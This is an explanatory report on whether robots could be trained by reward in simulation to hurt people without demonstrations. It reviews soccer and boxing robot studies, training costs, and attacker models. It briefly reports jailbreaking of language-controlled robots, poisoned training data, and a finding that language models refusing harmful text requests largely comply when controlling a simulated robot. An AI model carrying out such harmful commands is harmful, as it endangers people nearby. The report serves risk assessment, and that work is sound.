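# Reinforcement learning in simulation as a way to train harmful robot skills without demonstrations

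## Background: learning a robot skill from reward

Engineers increasingly train robots instead of programming each movement by hand. Training produces a policy, which is a program (usually a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into commands for its joints. Some policies learn by copying demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task, made for instance by a person steering the robot. Others learn by trial and error in a simulator, where a reward function scores how well the policy is doing at each moment. This second method, called reinforcement learning, can work without any demonstrations. Demonstrations are scarce and expensive, and the ones on the market show robots pouring coffee and sorting parcels. Reinforcement learning therefore raises the question of whether a shortage of demonstrations still holds back someone who wants a robot to hurt people.

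### Learning by imitation, and what it costs

In behavioural cloning, a robot learns a skill by copying a person. The person controls the robot from a distance (teleoperation) while a computer records the robot's state and camera images. As *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains, a network receives the state and camera image from one point in a recording and predicts the next action. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. This method has the great advantage that the recordings fit the robot's body, because they were made with that body, but every example takes up a robot and a person's working time.

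The method matters most for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into robot movements. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) contrasts the text and images already abundant on the internet with robot action data, which someone has to collect. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes collecting it by teleoperation as costly and hard to scale. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

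Robot demonstrations are expensive to collect. Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) follows a worker at the startup Encord who steers mechanical arms through the same coffee task hundreds of times. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 for an hour of data. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, report a quote of $117 for an hour of teleoperated data in China, and $290 for the labour alone in North America. In The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, the manager of a large training centre in Beijing says even one basic skill needs thousands of sets of data. Fewer than 5 percent of the humanoids China shipped in half a year could do practical work on a production line, which he blames on the shortage of good data. His business produces such data, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but the robotics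 papers agree that the data is scarce.

The shortage may not last. Zhang and colleagues replaced the teleoperator with a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. From one short recording of the robot in its surroundings, the agent rebuilt the task in simulation and wrote a controller for it. A video model then turned the simulated attempts into realistic camera footage. Policies trained only on this synthetic data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on a real two-armed robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated examples. The test covered five tasks on one kind of robot. An hour of synthetic data cost $107 on average, only slightly less than the Chinese quote, but the method needs no operator for each new example. Someone who planned to teach a harmful skill by imitation would still have to produce examples, by hand or by machine, whereas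 reinforcement learning doesn't require them.

### The training loop

Training by reward is a loop that a computer runs millions of times. For a robot learning to walk, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The simulator holds a state: the position and speed of every part of a virtual robot, along with the ground it stands on.
2. From the state, the software works out an observation, which contains only what the physical robot will be able to sense. For walking, that means such things as joint angles, joint speeds and the direction of gravity. Engineers usually add noise, since real sensors are noisy too.
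3. The policy turns the observation into an action, typically a target angle for each joint.
4. The physics engine calculates what the robot's body does over the next fraction of a second. This produces a new state.
5. The reward function scores the result. A walking robot scores mainly for matching the speed that the training program has asked for, and loses points for things like leaning over.
6. The learning algorithm stores the step. Using batches of stored steps, it adjusts the policy so that actions which led to better scores become more likely.

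At first the actions are close to random and the robot falls over, so the simulator stands it back up and starts another attempt. Many algorithms train a second network alongside the policy, called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Because the critic is needed only during training, it can use information that no real sensor could supply. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control for an Inline Skating Humanoid Robot* (2026), the policy receives 74 numbers, all available on the physical robot, while the critic receives 88, including noiseless versions of the same measurements.

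A single simulated robot would learn slowly, so engineers run thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor and train one policy on the experience of all of them. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which presents a widely known simulator from NVIDIA, credits this approach with cutting training times from days to hours and making large-scale training feasible on consumer-grade hardware. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two commercial humanoids in 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, then ran them on the physical robots.

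That figure counts only the computing time of one training run. It leaves out the work of building the simulation and finding algorithm settings that make fast training stable. Seo and colleagues describe a longer cycle, in which engineers train a policy, put it on the robot, discover where the simulator was wrong, correct it and train again until the result is reliable. Fast training shortens each round of this cycle, but engineers still need a robot to test on and someone who can tell why a test went badly.

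Deployment is simpler than training. Engineers copy the policy to the robot's computer, where it continues to turn observations into joint targets many times a second. The policy is a file of numbers that contains no statement of what the reward was for, and it runs without the simulator, critic or reward function. Running it on the physical robot with no further training is called zero-shot transfer. This usually depends on domain randomisation, which means varying friction, mass and similar properties during training so that the policy tolerates their real values.

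### What the learner maximises

A policy that grabbed the largest reward available at each instant would walk badly, because a step that scores well now may end in a fall a second later. Training therefore aims at a total over the whole attempt, called the return. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose small humanoids learned one-against-one soccer in simulation, define it in the standard way. In slightly simplified notation:

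$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ is its return. The time step $t$ runs from 0, the start of the attempt, to $T$, its end, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, and multiplying by $\gamma^t$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The large sigma adds up the discounted rewards. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over all the ways an attempt might go, since starting positions vary and the policy acts partly at random during training.

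The formula does not restrict what $r_t$ measures. To move from walking to soccer, an engineer writes a new reward function and adds a ball and a goal to the simulator, but the loop and the definition of the return stay the same. The main worry about misuse is that someone could apply the same method to a harmful skill.

Some skills are harder to learn from reward than others, because the algorithm can only reinforce success that occurs at least occasionally, and a robot that moves at random may never succeed. Understanding AI reports that practically every company making humanoids trains them to walk using reward in simulation, but that the method works less well for manipulation, where a robot has to handle objects. It describes a 2017 attempt to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only the finished job did not work. The researchers then tried reward shaping, which adds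 smaller rewards for intermediate progress, and the robot learned in 50 hours of training, though its technique was awkward. When they supplied 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and the technique improved. The experiment is old, and simulators have become far faster since, but it shows why the choice is rarely between examples alone and reward alone. A person without examples can train a robot to walk, but skills that depend on fine contact with objects still take longer to train without them, and the results are worse.

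### Why a motor policy cannot refuse

A chatbot may decline a dangerous request because its developer trained it to recognise such requests. A policy that only moves joints has no equivalent safeguard. The walking policy in *Booster Gym* (2025), for example, receives the direction of gravity, the body's rate of turning, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous action, and a command made of three numbers: forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. It outputs adjustments to the joint angles. Its input contains no words, so there is no request for it to refuse, and the same three numbers can command the robot to walk towards a door or towards a person.

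Newer policies that use vision are not much different. The humanoid in *Echo in the Steps* (2026) crosses obstacles using depth images, which record how far away things are at only 18 by 32 points. Its other inputs are again body readings and a speed command, and its output is a target for each of 29 joints. A person may well appear in a depth image, but as a shape at a certain distance, much as a crate would.

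Training also does nothing to make the network represent harm unless harm affects the reward. The network may develop internal signals for balance or for contact with the ground, because these affect the reward. It would learn to treat a person differently from a post only if the reward depended on the difference. Haarnoja and colleagues provide a mild example from soccer. Their critic assigned low value to positions close to the opponent, which they attribute to a penalty for interference that they had included in the reward.

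*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models, which understand words and recognise objects, on pairs of safe and hazardous tasks. Both tasks in a pair require the same movement, such as setting a power bank down on a tray or on a hot stove, so refusal can be distinguished from clumsiness. The models were trained only on the safe versions. As they improved at these, they also became more likely to carry out the hazardous ones, and trials with a physical robot arm confirmed the problem. Training on examples of refusing led the models to refuse, but they then tended to react to surface features when the safe and unsafe scenes looked or sounded alike. These models did not pick up caution from learning the safe tasks, and a network that receives joint angles and a speed command has far less information from which to learn it.

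Any refusal must therefore come from outside the policy. A person can decline to train it or to switch it on. A language model that passes orders to the robot can refuse, but Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) found in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* that refusals fell from 73 percent of harmful requests in text to between 18 and 25 percent when the models controlled a simulated robot. Separate software can check commands before they reach the motors, and hardware can limit what the motors do. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* for layered safeguards that take account of context, and *From bits to atoms* (2026) likewise spreads a robot's defences over several layers, from physical interaction to the cloud services that support it.

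A policy trained from scratch also has no safety training to undo. It starts as a network of random numbers, and everything it learns comes from its author's reward and simulator. By contrast, someone who wants to misuse a language model with built-in refusals has to get around them or train them away.

### The attacker considered

Someone misusing this method would have a robot and train a new policy for it, choosing the simulator and writing the reward function. The reward would be harm-directed, meaning that a higher score corresponds to more harm to a person. To use the trained policy, they would also need low-level control access, meaning the permission and means to command the robot's joints directly rather than only through the maker's built-in movements.

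Most published work on dangerous robots is about people other than those who train harmful skills themselves. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, divide the physical risks into purposeful and accidental harm. For purposeful harm with robots already on sale, they concentrate on jailbreaking, in which an attacker words a request so that a language-controlled robot ignores its safeguards. This attacker uses skills the robot already has, so no training run is needed. Better refusals in the language model would make jailbreaking harder, but they do nothing against someone who doesn't use a language model.

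An attacker can also corrupt the training of somebody else's robot. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) mentions poisoned training data and hostile prompts as ways to induce behaviour the attacker wants. The developer is the victim in this case and has good reason to inspect the data, but when the attacker is the developer, nobody involved in the training is looking for sabotage.

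Accidents, by contrast, involve harm that nobody wants. Perlo and colleagues trace them to badly specified goals, hardware faults and differences between the simulator and the world, among other causes. Some of these problems would also affect a malicious developer. A reward that doesn't match the developer's intent, or a simulator that models friction incorrectly, spoils a harmful project as easily as a harmless one.

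## Walking and soccer learned from reward in simulation

Soccer is a useful test of how much a robot can learn from reward. A player has to walk, turn, kick and get up after a fall, and when to do each depends on where the ball and the opponent are, so an engineer can't script a match in advance. The reference case is a study by Haarnoja and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in *Science Robotics* in April 2024. Soccer robots have advanced since then, but the study is still valuable because the team reported in detail what they trained, how long it took and what went wrong.

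### Two skills, then a match

The team used the Robotis OP3, a battery-powered humanoid that stands 51 cm tall, weighs 3.5 kg and has 20 motorised joints. Two of these robots played each other on a 5 m by 4 m pitch. Forty times a second, the policy received the robot's joint angles, acceleration, rate of turning and direction of gravity, along with the positions of the ball, the opponent and both goals. It returned a target angle for every joint. The team gave it no recordings of people or robots playing soccer.

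Training the whole game from scratch failed because a robot that can neither get up nor play almost never does both by chance. The team therefore trained the two skills separately before combining them.

When learning to score, the simulated robot started each attempt standing, with the ball at a random spot. Its opponent ran an untrained policy, fell over almost immediately and stayed on the ground. The reward mainly counted goals, with shaping rewards for moving forward and approaching the ball. An attempt ended if the robot fell or left the pitch, or after 50 seconds.

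Learning to get up took more help from the engineers. They took a few key poses from the manufacturer's routine for getting up from the front or back, and rewarded the policy for matching a target pose blended from these. The target changed every 1.5 seconds on average, so the policy learned to move between many positions on the way up. With the final standing pose as its target, the trained policy gets the robot to its feet.

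The policy for the full match began by copying these two skill policies, a step called distillation. While the robot was upright, each update adjusted the match policy to increase this quantity:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q(s,a)\right]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{skill}}\right)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the match policy $\pi$ differs from the scoring policy $\pi_{\text{skill}}$ in its choice of actions. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the match policy is trained only to maximize the return, to 1, where it is trained only to copy the scoring policy. The software raised $\lambda$ while the predicted return was below a preset threshold and lowered it to zero once the return passed the threshold. When the robot was on the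 ground, the get-up policy replaced the scoring policy in the formula.

The match policy therefore began by imitating other policies, which had themselves learned from reward. It finished by learning from reward alone and could change both skills and the movements between them. Apart from the key poses for getting up, no person had to perform or record anything. This shows that a learner can make its own demonstrations when human ones are scarce.

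In self-play, the robot trains against copies of itself. The team drew these at random from an untrained copy and those saved during the first quarter of training. Early copies are weaker, so the opposition improved slowly. When the team drew from all saved copies instead, training became unstable and the results were worse. The team also tried training robots against the six fixed opponents used for evaluation. Robots trained by self-play did slightly better against these six, even though they had not trained against them directly. With self-play, engineers don't have to collect data on how opponents behave, but the opponents have the same body as the learner, so self-play doesn't provide a model of how a person moves.

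Training took 14 and 158 hours for the two skills and 68 hours for the match, a total of 240 hours, or ten days if the runs followed one another. In that time the simulated robots accumulated about two and a half years of experience. The 158-hour run taught scoring against an opponent lying on the ground. Its learning curve levelled off early, but the team found that robots trained for longer got better at anticipating the ball and at kicking it while it moved.

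### The comparison with scripted movements

The OP3 comes with scripted controllers for walking, turning, kicking and getting up. They play back fixed joint movements without adjusting to what happens as the robot moves. The team tuned the walking and turning scripts on a real robot (the other two had no settings to tune), then compared each script with the learned policy on the physical robot, usually over ten trials. The percentages come from unrounded measurements.

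| Measure | Scripted | Learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | 0.20 m/s | 0.57 m/s | 181% faster |
| Turning speed | 41° per second | 163° per second | 302% faster |
| Time to get up | 2.52 s | 0.93 s | 63% less |
| Ball speed, standing kick | 2.07 m/s | 2.02 m/s | 3% slower |
| Ball speed, kick with a run-up | not possible | 2.77 m/s | 34% faster than the scripted standing kick |

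Much of the gain came from movements that an engineer would hesitate to script. The scripted walk keeps the robot's weight over its feet and its soles nearly parallel to the floor. In the learned walk, the robot leans forward, pushes off from the edge of its foot and lands on its heel. It turns by spinning on a corner of one foot.

These figures overstate the learned policy's advantage in some respects. The scripted kick can't take a run-up because it doesn't use the ball's position, and from a standing start the two kicks were about equal. The learned policy also fell in 3 of 13 turning trials, while the script fell in none of 10, and the team left the falls out of the average speed.

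The scripts were also weak baselines. Haarnoja and colleagues cite earlier work that optimised walking controllers of the type used by leading teams at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. On a simulated OP3 with unrealistically strong motors, those controllers reached 0.45 metres per second and turned at 115 degrees per second. On the physical robot, the learned policy walked about a quarter faster and turned about 40 percent faster. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but these margins are probably a better guide to what reward learning gained over careful hand engineering.

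Besides speed, learning from reward reduces the need for hand engineering. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (Spraggett, 2023), an undergraduate thesis from the University of Toronto's robot soccer team, explains that creating and tuning a walking controller for a custom robot can take years and considerable knowledge. With reward learning, an engineer instead specifies what counts as walking well, and the robot learns the movements by training in simulation.

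### Tactics nobody programmed

The result most relevant to misuse is that the robots learned to deal with an opponent. The team tested this with short set pieces. In one, run in simulation, the opponent stood still with the ball. In all ten trials the learned player first walked to the line between the ball and its own goal, where it could block a shot, then turned towards the ball. When the opponent started away from the ball, the player went straight to the ball in all ten trials. Some RoboCup teams program this kind of defence by hand, but here it emerged because the training reward penalised conceding goals, which blocking shots helps prevent.

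In another set piece on the physical pitch, a stationary opponent stood halfway between the player and the ball. The player walked around the opponent in all ten trials and scored in nine. It also adjusted its footwork to the situation, taking an average of 30 short steps towards an opponent who had the ball, but 20 longer strides towards a loose ball. Human defenders also shorten their steps so that they can react quickly, but the team doesn't claim to know whether the robot did so for the same reason.

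The critic's estimates fit this behaviour, falling when the opponent stood between the ball and the target goal and rising when the player was positioned to block a shot. In early two-on-two experiments, a player also held back if its teammate was closer to the ball, although these players moved less nimbly.

These tactics are modest, and the opponents in the set pieces did not move. But nobody wrote rules for blocking, going around an opponent or shortening the stride. The team specified an outcome, and training produced behaviour towards the opponent that achieved it. Someone who trains a robot by reward therefore doesn't need to know the tactics in advance, but does need a simulator that contains everything the tactics depend on, here a ball, two goals, an opponent and boundaries.

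### What the small robots depended on

The game was much simpler than soccer. It was one against one, with no fouls or kick-offs, and ramps around the edge returned the ball to the pitch.

The policy also depended on external cameras to locate the ball and the opponent. Fourteen motion-capture cameras on a frame around the pitch tracked reflective markers on the robots and the ball, and a computer sent the positions to the robots by radio. This dependence would severely limit misuse, since the robot could act only in a room that its operator had equipped, and only towards things that carry markers.

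The team began to address this limit by building a visual model of their laboratory from photographs and training a policy that used images from the robot's own camera. The policy scored all ten penalties in simulation and six of ten on the physical robot, where it hit the post three times. The visual model reproduced only one room, so a new location would have needed a new model.

The robots were small and fragile. Hip joints worked loose and joint sensors lost their calibration, so the team had to maintain the robots regularly. The policy was so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only five to ten minutes before recharging. The key poses for getting up came from a routine written for this robot, and Haarnoja and colleagues warn that choosing such poses by hand may be impractical for more dynamic robots. They did not test their method on larger robots.

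### Larger robots that use their own cameras

In 2023 it was far from obvious that skills learned in simulation would work on a real robot. Spraggett wrote that April that no team in RoboCup's humanoid league had yet managed to use reinforcement learning for movement or kicking on a physical robot. He trained a simulated 50 cm robot to kick, walk and jump. The learned skills outperformed earlier methods in simulation but did not transfer to the real robot.

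Two years later, a team using a learned controller won the league's adult-size competition. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the controller, which runs on the Booster T1. This humanoid is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kg, more than eight times as much as the OP3. It has a camera on its head, and detection software estimates the ball's position from each image. The policy receives that estimate along with the body readings and an estimated direction to the goal.

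A camera on a moving head gives late and noisy measurements, and often loses the ball. Wang and colleagues reproduced these faults in the simulator, so the policy learned to act on poor information. Its memory of roughly the last second lets it estimate the ball's position more accurately than the camera alone, which cut the typical error in the second before a kick from 34 cm to 19 cm. The robot also turned its head and body to search for a lost ball, even when the team removed the rewards for keeping the ball in view. Like the blocking in the DeepMind games, this behaviour served the main aim without being rewarded itself.

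On the physical T1, the team ran ten trials from each of several set ball positions. The robot scored about 80 to 90 percent of the time from positions near the goal and 60 to 70 percent from those further back, without falling. The training used no data from the places where the robot later played, whose surfaces included grass, soil, asphalt and rubber. In two competitions in 2025, the team scored 76 goals and conceded 11. The match results reflect more than the learned skill because the controller was one module of a larger system, but the games were fully autonomous, opponents got in the way, and the venues allowed little time for adjustment.

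This policy was trained partly with reference motions, unlike the DeepMind soccer policy. The team used adversarial motion priors, a method in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from a set of expert movements. The policy earns extra reward when the second network has difficulty telling them apart. This steers the robot towards a natural way of moving and away from the many awkward ones it would otherwise have to try, but the expert movements don't show it how to win a game or where to kick the ball.

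*DAVIS* (Jin, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed the separate ball detector. Its robot, the Noetix E1, has 25 joints and a depth camera on its head. One network takes a small depth image and recent body readings and produces all the joint targets, including those for the neck. During training, the simulator gave the network the true positions of the ball and goal, then gradually replaced them with the network's own estimates. The success rate fell to zero without the part of the network that makes these estimates. It was also zero for penalties and dribbling when the team locked the neck, because the ball kept leaving the camera's view.

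Jin and colleagues tested penalties on grass with the ball 1.5 metres from the goal, counting a success only if the robot scored with a single kick. It scored on 26 of 38 attempts from the easiest starting positions, 28 of 49 from the medium ones and 33 of 60 from the hardest. In dribbling tests, the robot reached a target in 22 of 28 trials, got past an obstacle in 19 of 28 and wove between targets in 17 of 28. A person chose the dribbling direction with a joystick, while the policy controlled balance, footwork and contact with the ball. Shooting and dribbling were separate policies. Both used adversarial motion priors, but Jin and colleagues do not identify the source of the reference movements.

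The hit rates of the T1 and the E1 are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues let the T1 kick again as long as the ball stayed in play, whereas the E1 had one chance and also had to find the ball in raw depth images. Together, the two projects show that a robot of useful size can usually approach an object and strike it in a chosen direction using only the sensors it carries, though it often misses.

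*SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combined several skills in one policy, also on the E1. A command selects trapping, dribbling or shooting, and it shifts gradually from one to the next when the skill changes. The team used motion capture to record people performing soccer movements and adapted the recordings to the robot's body, so this system relied on human motion data. Each skill had its own set of reference movements and its own critic, since a situation that is promising for a shot may be poor for a dribble.

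The hardest test in simulation was to trap the ball, dribble it past three points and shoot. The full method completed this sequence in 81.7 percent of 1,000 trials, compared with 45.6 percent for the best alternative. The physical robot's success rate averaged 72.5 percent over four soccer tasks. The team used motion-capture cameras to track the robot, ball and goal, and also tried a version that relied on a head-mounted camera.

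One alternative received only the task rewards, with no reference motions. It trapped the ball almost every time but never completed the dribble, so it scored zero on the full sequence. The team gave every method the same task rewards and the same maximum amount of training. This is some of the clearest evidence that reward alone becomes less adequate as skills get harder, though it doesn't prove that dribbling can't be learned this way. Ye and colleagues designed the task rewards to work alongside reference motions, and someone determined to do without reference motions would have added more reward shaping or trained for longer. The DeepMind robots did learn to handle a ball from reward, but they were small and light, and their training took ten days.

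The later robots were larger and could see, but they left more of the decisions to a person or a fixed program instead of the learned policy. In Jin and colleagues' system, an operator steered the dribbling, and in SkillX's simulated sequences, a fixed program issued the next command whenever the robot finished a step. This division of work makes a skill easier to train, and it means a robot can be useful to its operator, for good or bad purposes, without learning any tactics.

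### How training time fell

The DeepMind project took days partly because a whole game is hard to learn. Walking is easier, and the time needed to learn it has fallen to minutes. According to Seo and colleagues, researchers first ran simulators in parallel by starting many processes on ordinary processors. The simulation was slow, and managing the processes used up much of the time saved. Around 2021, simulation moved to graphics processors, and training on many standard tasks dropped from hours to minutes.

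Humanoids benefited less at first. Training still took hours because domain randomisation, rough ground and pushes all make it harder for an untrained policy to keep the robot upright long enough to learn. Seo and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card by changing the learning algorithm. They used algorithms that keep old simulated steps and learn from them repeatedly, whereas the standard choice, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), discards each batch of steps after learning from it. Reusing steps helps when simulation is the slowest part of training, as it often is on rough terrain.

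They also simplified the reward. Walking rewards often have more than 20 terms that prescribe how the robot should hold its body and place its feet. Theirs had fewer than ten, and the same terms worked for both robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. In the most demanding version, the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds. Under these conditions, the robots learned to walk with the new algorithms but struggled with PPO.

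Walking took 15 minutes of computing to learn and soccer took ten days, but they are different tasks, so the ratio of those times is a poor measure of how much faster training has become. Soccer systems on larger robots still need more equipment than a single consumer graphics card. Jin and colleagues used eight cards of a similar class and had to train shooting and dribbling separately.

Bohlinger and Peters (2026) report in *STRIDE* that a humanoid learned to walk in 14 minutes. They counted the experience collected by one robot, as if it had practised in real time, rather than how long the computer ran. Seo and colleagues' 15 minutes is computing time, and because their computer ran thousands of robots at once, it covered far more than 15 minutes of practice.

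The distinction matters because Bohlinger and Peters want robots to learn on their own hardware, without a simulator. Four-legged robots have already learned to walk this way within minutes. A humanoid falls more often, and it also has trouble measuring its own reward. Walking rewards usually depend on the robot's speed, which a simulator knows exactly but which a physical robot can only estimate, unless external cameras track it. The inertial sensor in the robot's body measures acceleration instead. STRIDE therefore calculates the acceleration needed to reach the requested speed and rewards the robot for producing it. For movement along one direction:

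$$r=\frac{\bar{\alpha}\,(2\bar{g}-\bar{\alpha})}{\alpha_{\max}^{2}}$$

The measured acceleration is $\bar{\alpha}$ and the goal acceleration is $\bar{g}$, both smoothed over time because the body speeds up and slows down within every step. The constant $\alpha_{\max}$ is the largest goal acceleration the method uses. The reward is zero when the robot stands still, highest when its acceleration matches the goal, zero again at twice the goal, and negative beyond that. Since a robot walking at a steady speed no longer accelerates, another term rewards it for holding its speed, which the software estimates by adding up past accelerations.

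Two other measures saved practice time. Stiffer control of the joints made the result of each action more predictable. The algorithm also learned from mirrored versions of its steps, since a step to the left is equivalent to a step to the right under mirrored conditions. With both measures, the robot learned to walk in all four runs within 12 to 14 minutes of practice, while only five of ten runs without them succeeded within 83 minutes.

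Bohlinger and Peters trained and tested the G1 and T1 only in simulation, and name the physical robots as future work. The simulated sensor had no noise or bias. A real sensor has errors that add up over time, which they expect to affect the speed-holding reward. Their robots walked only straight ahead, at half a metre per second. Even the successful runs involved about 440 falls, nearly all before the robot could walk. With a physical humanoid, somebody would have to stand the robot back up after each fall and repair the damage.

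If the method works on hardware, it would remove the need for an accurate simulator, but only for skills that a robot can score with its own sensors. For example, an inertial sensor can measure forward acceleration but can't detect whether a ball has gone into a goal.

### What the minutes leave out

The settings for the 15-minute runs needed a lot of adjustment. Seo and colleagues changed how the algorithm combines the estimates of its two critics, how it scales the signals inside the network, how much it explores and how strongly it discounts later rewards. A straightforward version of one of their two algorithms had been unstable on humanoids. The best discount factor was 0.97 for walking but 0.99 for following recorded human motion.

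They have published their code, so anyone can start from their settings to make one of these two robots walk. The tuning took a lot of work the first time, but almost none is needed to repeat that task. The same is true of the simulators and many robot models. The 15 minutes is therefore a fair indication of the effort needed to repeat published work on walking, but a poor indication of the effort needed to train a new skill.

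New skills require new engineering work. Haarnoja and colleagues found the weights of their reward terms through an extensive search, which is not included in the hours they report for the final policies. Jin and colleagues had to tune both the rewards and the order in which training became harder by hand for every skill, and they describe their pipeline as "a recipe, not an automatic one". When they switched on all the rewards at full strength from the start, success at simulated penalties fell from 84 to 62 percent. Ye and colleagues began with long periods of a single skill and then switched between skills more often. Without this schedule, success on their hardest sequence fell from 81.7 to 30.4 percent. Both comparisons kept the robot, the rewards and the algorithm the same and changed only the training schedule, which the researchers had to choose.

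Testing on a real robot adds costs even after a good training run. Jin and colleagues protected their robot with a tether or a member of staff, and fitted an emergency stop and automatic shutdown in case of a fall. A person working alone could spend less on these precautions but would risk breaking the robot. Cheap computing lets that person make many more attempts in simulation, but there is less published work to consult when an attempt at a skill beyond walking fails.

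## How much human motion data agile skills still need

Nobody steered the soccer robots through a match to teach them, but several learned from recorded reference movements. Whether reinforcement learning can do without demonstrations therefore depends on whether such recordings count as demonstrations. This matters for misuse because training a skill that needs recordings is at least as hard as getting them.

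### What "demonstration-free" can mean

Robot demonstrations, the more expensive kind of data, include the commands that moved the robot's joints. A human motion reference records only how a person's body moved, and software has to adapt it to the robot's proportions and joints, which is called retargeting. Some training uses neither kind of data.

"Demonstration-free" can mean three things. Often it means only that nobody steered a robot through the task, although recordings of people may have shaped how it moves. It can also mean that the robot learned the new skill without recordings but started with a whole-body controller trained on them. In the strict sense, no recordings were used at any stage. Policies that learn to walk from reward alone meet this strict standard. DeepMind's soccer players come close, but key poses helped them learn to get up.

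### How recordings enter the training

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) distinguishes methods that track a recording from methods that match its style. Tracking became popular with DeepMimic, a 2018 method for simulated characters. The more closely the robot's pose and speed match the recording at each moment, the higher the reward. The policy receives the recorded pose as part of its input. A recording of someone walking, for example, shows the positions of the legs but not the effort at each joint, so the policy learns by trial and error which motor commands produce those positions without a fall.

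A tracking policy can repeat a movement but can't decide when to use it. Adversarial motion priors, a method from 2021 that several of the soccer teams used, give the policy more freedom because it no longer has to follow a recording moment by moment. A second network judges its style, and the policy earns a style reward in addition to the task reward. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Badminton*, add the two in this form:

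$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+w\,r_t^{\text{style}},\qquad r_t^{\text{style}}=-\log(1-D)$$

Here $D$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that a movement came from the reference data, and $w$ sets how much style counts. Suppose a robot is learning to walk at a requested speed. If the judge estimates a 10 percent chance that the robot's stride came from the recordings, the style reward is about 0.1. At 50 percent it is 0.7, and at 90 percent it is 2.3. The robot can still walk at speeds that no recording contains, as long as its movements resemble the recorded ones.

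Someone training a new skill may never handle any motion data if they reuse a whole-body controller that has already learned from it. Engineers first train a tracking policy on many recordings and then freeze its parameters. A new policy learns the task by sending movement commands to this controller instead of setting every joint itself. This helps most early in training, when the new policy acts almost at random. Random joint targets usually make a humanoid fall, while random commands to a good controller tend to produce recognisable movements, so the new policy can spend its attempts on the task instead of on staying upright.

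### Boxing with recorded movement

Boxing between two robots is the closest published evidence on harmful skills. Each robot has to reach and hit a moving opponent and stay on its feet while the opponent hits back. In January, *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presented a boxing system for the Unitree G1 humanoid. An August version of the paper (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison that helps separate the effects of the different uses of motion data.

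The team used motion capture to record about 15 minutes of professional boxers' strikes, defence, footwork and the transitions between them, then doubled this to about 30 minutes by mirroring it from left to right. The recordings are close to demonstrations because they contain most of the physical technique and leave the policy to learn when to use it. The team trained a tracking policy on them and compressed it into a controller. The boxing policy then practised against a stationary opponent before learning by self-play.

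In simulation, the team tested several versions against the same opponent. They measured how many attempted strikes landed and how much of the time the robot faced its opponent at striking distance.

| Version | Attempts that landed | Time in position |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.685 | 0.824 |
| Controller, no style judge | 0.490 | 0.720 |
| Joints set directly, with style judge | 0.285 | 0.465 |
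| Joints set directly, no motion data | 0.142 | 0.315 |
| Controller, no practice on a standing opponent | 0.050 | 0.120 |

Adding the style judge doubled the landing rate of the policy that set the joints directly, and the full system more than doubled it again. Motion data therefore helps both by discouraging awkward movement and by giving the learner a better set of actions to choose from.

The version in the bottom row, however, had the recordings and the controller but landed fewer of its attempts than the version with no motion data. Yin and colleagues explain that an untrained boxer almost never earns a reward when training starts with competition. A controller makes movements available, but the policy still needs an easier task to learn how to use them.

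The win rates are harder to interpret, because a bout ended as soon as any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground. The full system beat the version with no motion data in every bout, and beat the joint-level version with a style judge in 92.5 percent. Even the version that landed 5 percent of its attempts beat the one with no motion data in 94 percent of bouts, presumably because it stayed on its feet. The January paper supports this explanation. The full system scored 0.942 on a measure of upright posture, compared with 0.418 for self-play directly on the joints, and its motor torques changed about one eighth as much from one moment to the next.

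The threshold for a landed strike was low, so the rate includes light contact and doesn't measure how much damage a blow would do. The joint-level versions were baselines for the team's own method, and a team that wanted them to succeed would probably have tuned them for longer. The two papers also report identical win rates, but the January paper describes them as averages over 20 bouts and the August paper as averages over 20 rounds of 4,096 simultaneous bouts. The later description is more plausible, because 20 bouts can't produce a figure such as 68.52 percent, but the exact percentages still deserve little weight.

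The team also ran the policies on two physical G1s. Motion-capture cameras tracked markers on each robot's pelvis to measure the distance and direction between the robots, so they depended on an instrumented room, as DeepMind's soccer robots did. The paper describes stable exchanges with contact and includes photographs, which show that the movements transfer to hardware. It gives no win rates or landing rates for the physical robots, so the test doesn't establish how well they box.

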